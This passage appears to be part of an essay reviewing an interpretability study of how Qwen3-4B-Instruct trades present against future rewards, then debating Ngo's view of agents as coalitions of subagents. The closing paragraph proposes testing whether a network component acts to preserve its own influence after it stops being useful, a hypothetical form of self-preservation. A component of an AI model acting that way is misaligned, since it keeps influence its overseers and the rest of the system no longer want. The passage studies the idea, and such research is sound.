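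In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as it chose between earlier and later rewards. They trained simple classifiers to identify the model's preference from this activity. Accuracy peaked at 99.2 per cent in layer 26 of the series of layers through which the model processes text. They also copied activity from one run of the model into another to see which components changed its choice. Their methods located the preference in the same region, between layers 17 and 35, with a particularly strong effect at layer 24.

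Adding a suitable pattern of activity at layer 22 also changed the model's preference, multiplying the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the reverse pattern made the model favour the short term. Very strong interventions made its writing worse.

They measured discounting with a standard questionnaire and found rates below 0.005 per day for the model, compared with about 0.013 for people. With hyperbolic discounting, $100 in 100 days would be worth about $43 today at the human rate and at least $67 at the model's. Despite this patience, the model planned poorly in another test, which offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When it had a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet it chose the larger one about half the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options and almost not at all on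 the size of the reward. Several of the most advanced models got 95 to 100 per cent of these choices right.

The study is good evidence that activity in these layers affects how this model trades the present against the future. It doesn't show a patient part in conflict with an impatient one. A system with a single discount rate would also have to store it somewhere, and changing that rate would make its choices more or less patient. McClure's team faced the same difficulty when they looked for two systems in the brain. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also read from these layers how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so the layers aren't reserved for time preference. And when a model's choice under a deadline depends on which option comes first, it is doubtful that the model as a whole has a preference, let alone its parts.

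### Consulting others without containing them

Some agents seem to have no subagents. One critic of Ngo gave the example of a simple chess program, which searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula. Ngo replied that his theory concerns agents that have to form new concepts, and that the division into subagents stops at parts with very simple tasks. One such part might score 1 for picking up a cup within the next second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. He is willing to call this part a utility maximiser. That is a sensible place to stop, but it means that the smallest agents are not coalitions.

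Ngo's main argument for coalitions is that they are more robust. Suppose one subagent has devised a complicated plan, and another can't follow the reasoning but has learned that plans like this usually fail. An agent that lets the second subagent object in its own terms may avoid a costly mistake. This is plausible, but the subagents disagree about whether the plan will work, not about what is worth achieving, so an agent with one set of goals could listen to both as sources of evidence. Ngo expects coalitions and ideal maximisers to behave alike in the limit of very good planning, and concedes that his idea of robustness doesn't yet have a precise theory.

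Another reader generalized the objection. An agent can choose to consult others, real or imagined, and commit to following their answer before knowing what it is. It can then act exactly as a coalition of them would want, although none of them is part of it. For example, a woman might let two friends settle her holiday plans by a vote. On this view, the theory should explain how an agent decides whom to listen to, and doesn't need to assume that every capable agent is a coalition.

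The two accounts differ when the agent would do better by its own standards to stop listening. The woman can ignore her friends if they choose somewhere she would hate, unless she has bound herself to accept their choice. A member of a coalition keeps its influence even when the other members would prefer to be without it. To test which account fits a trained network, researchers could change the network's main goal so that consulting a certain component no longer helped, and give the network the means to bypass that component. If the network still deferred to it, the cause might be a protected subagent or a habit left over from training. The researchers would then have to check whether the component did anything to preserve its influence.
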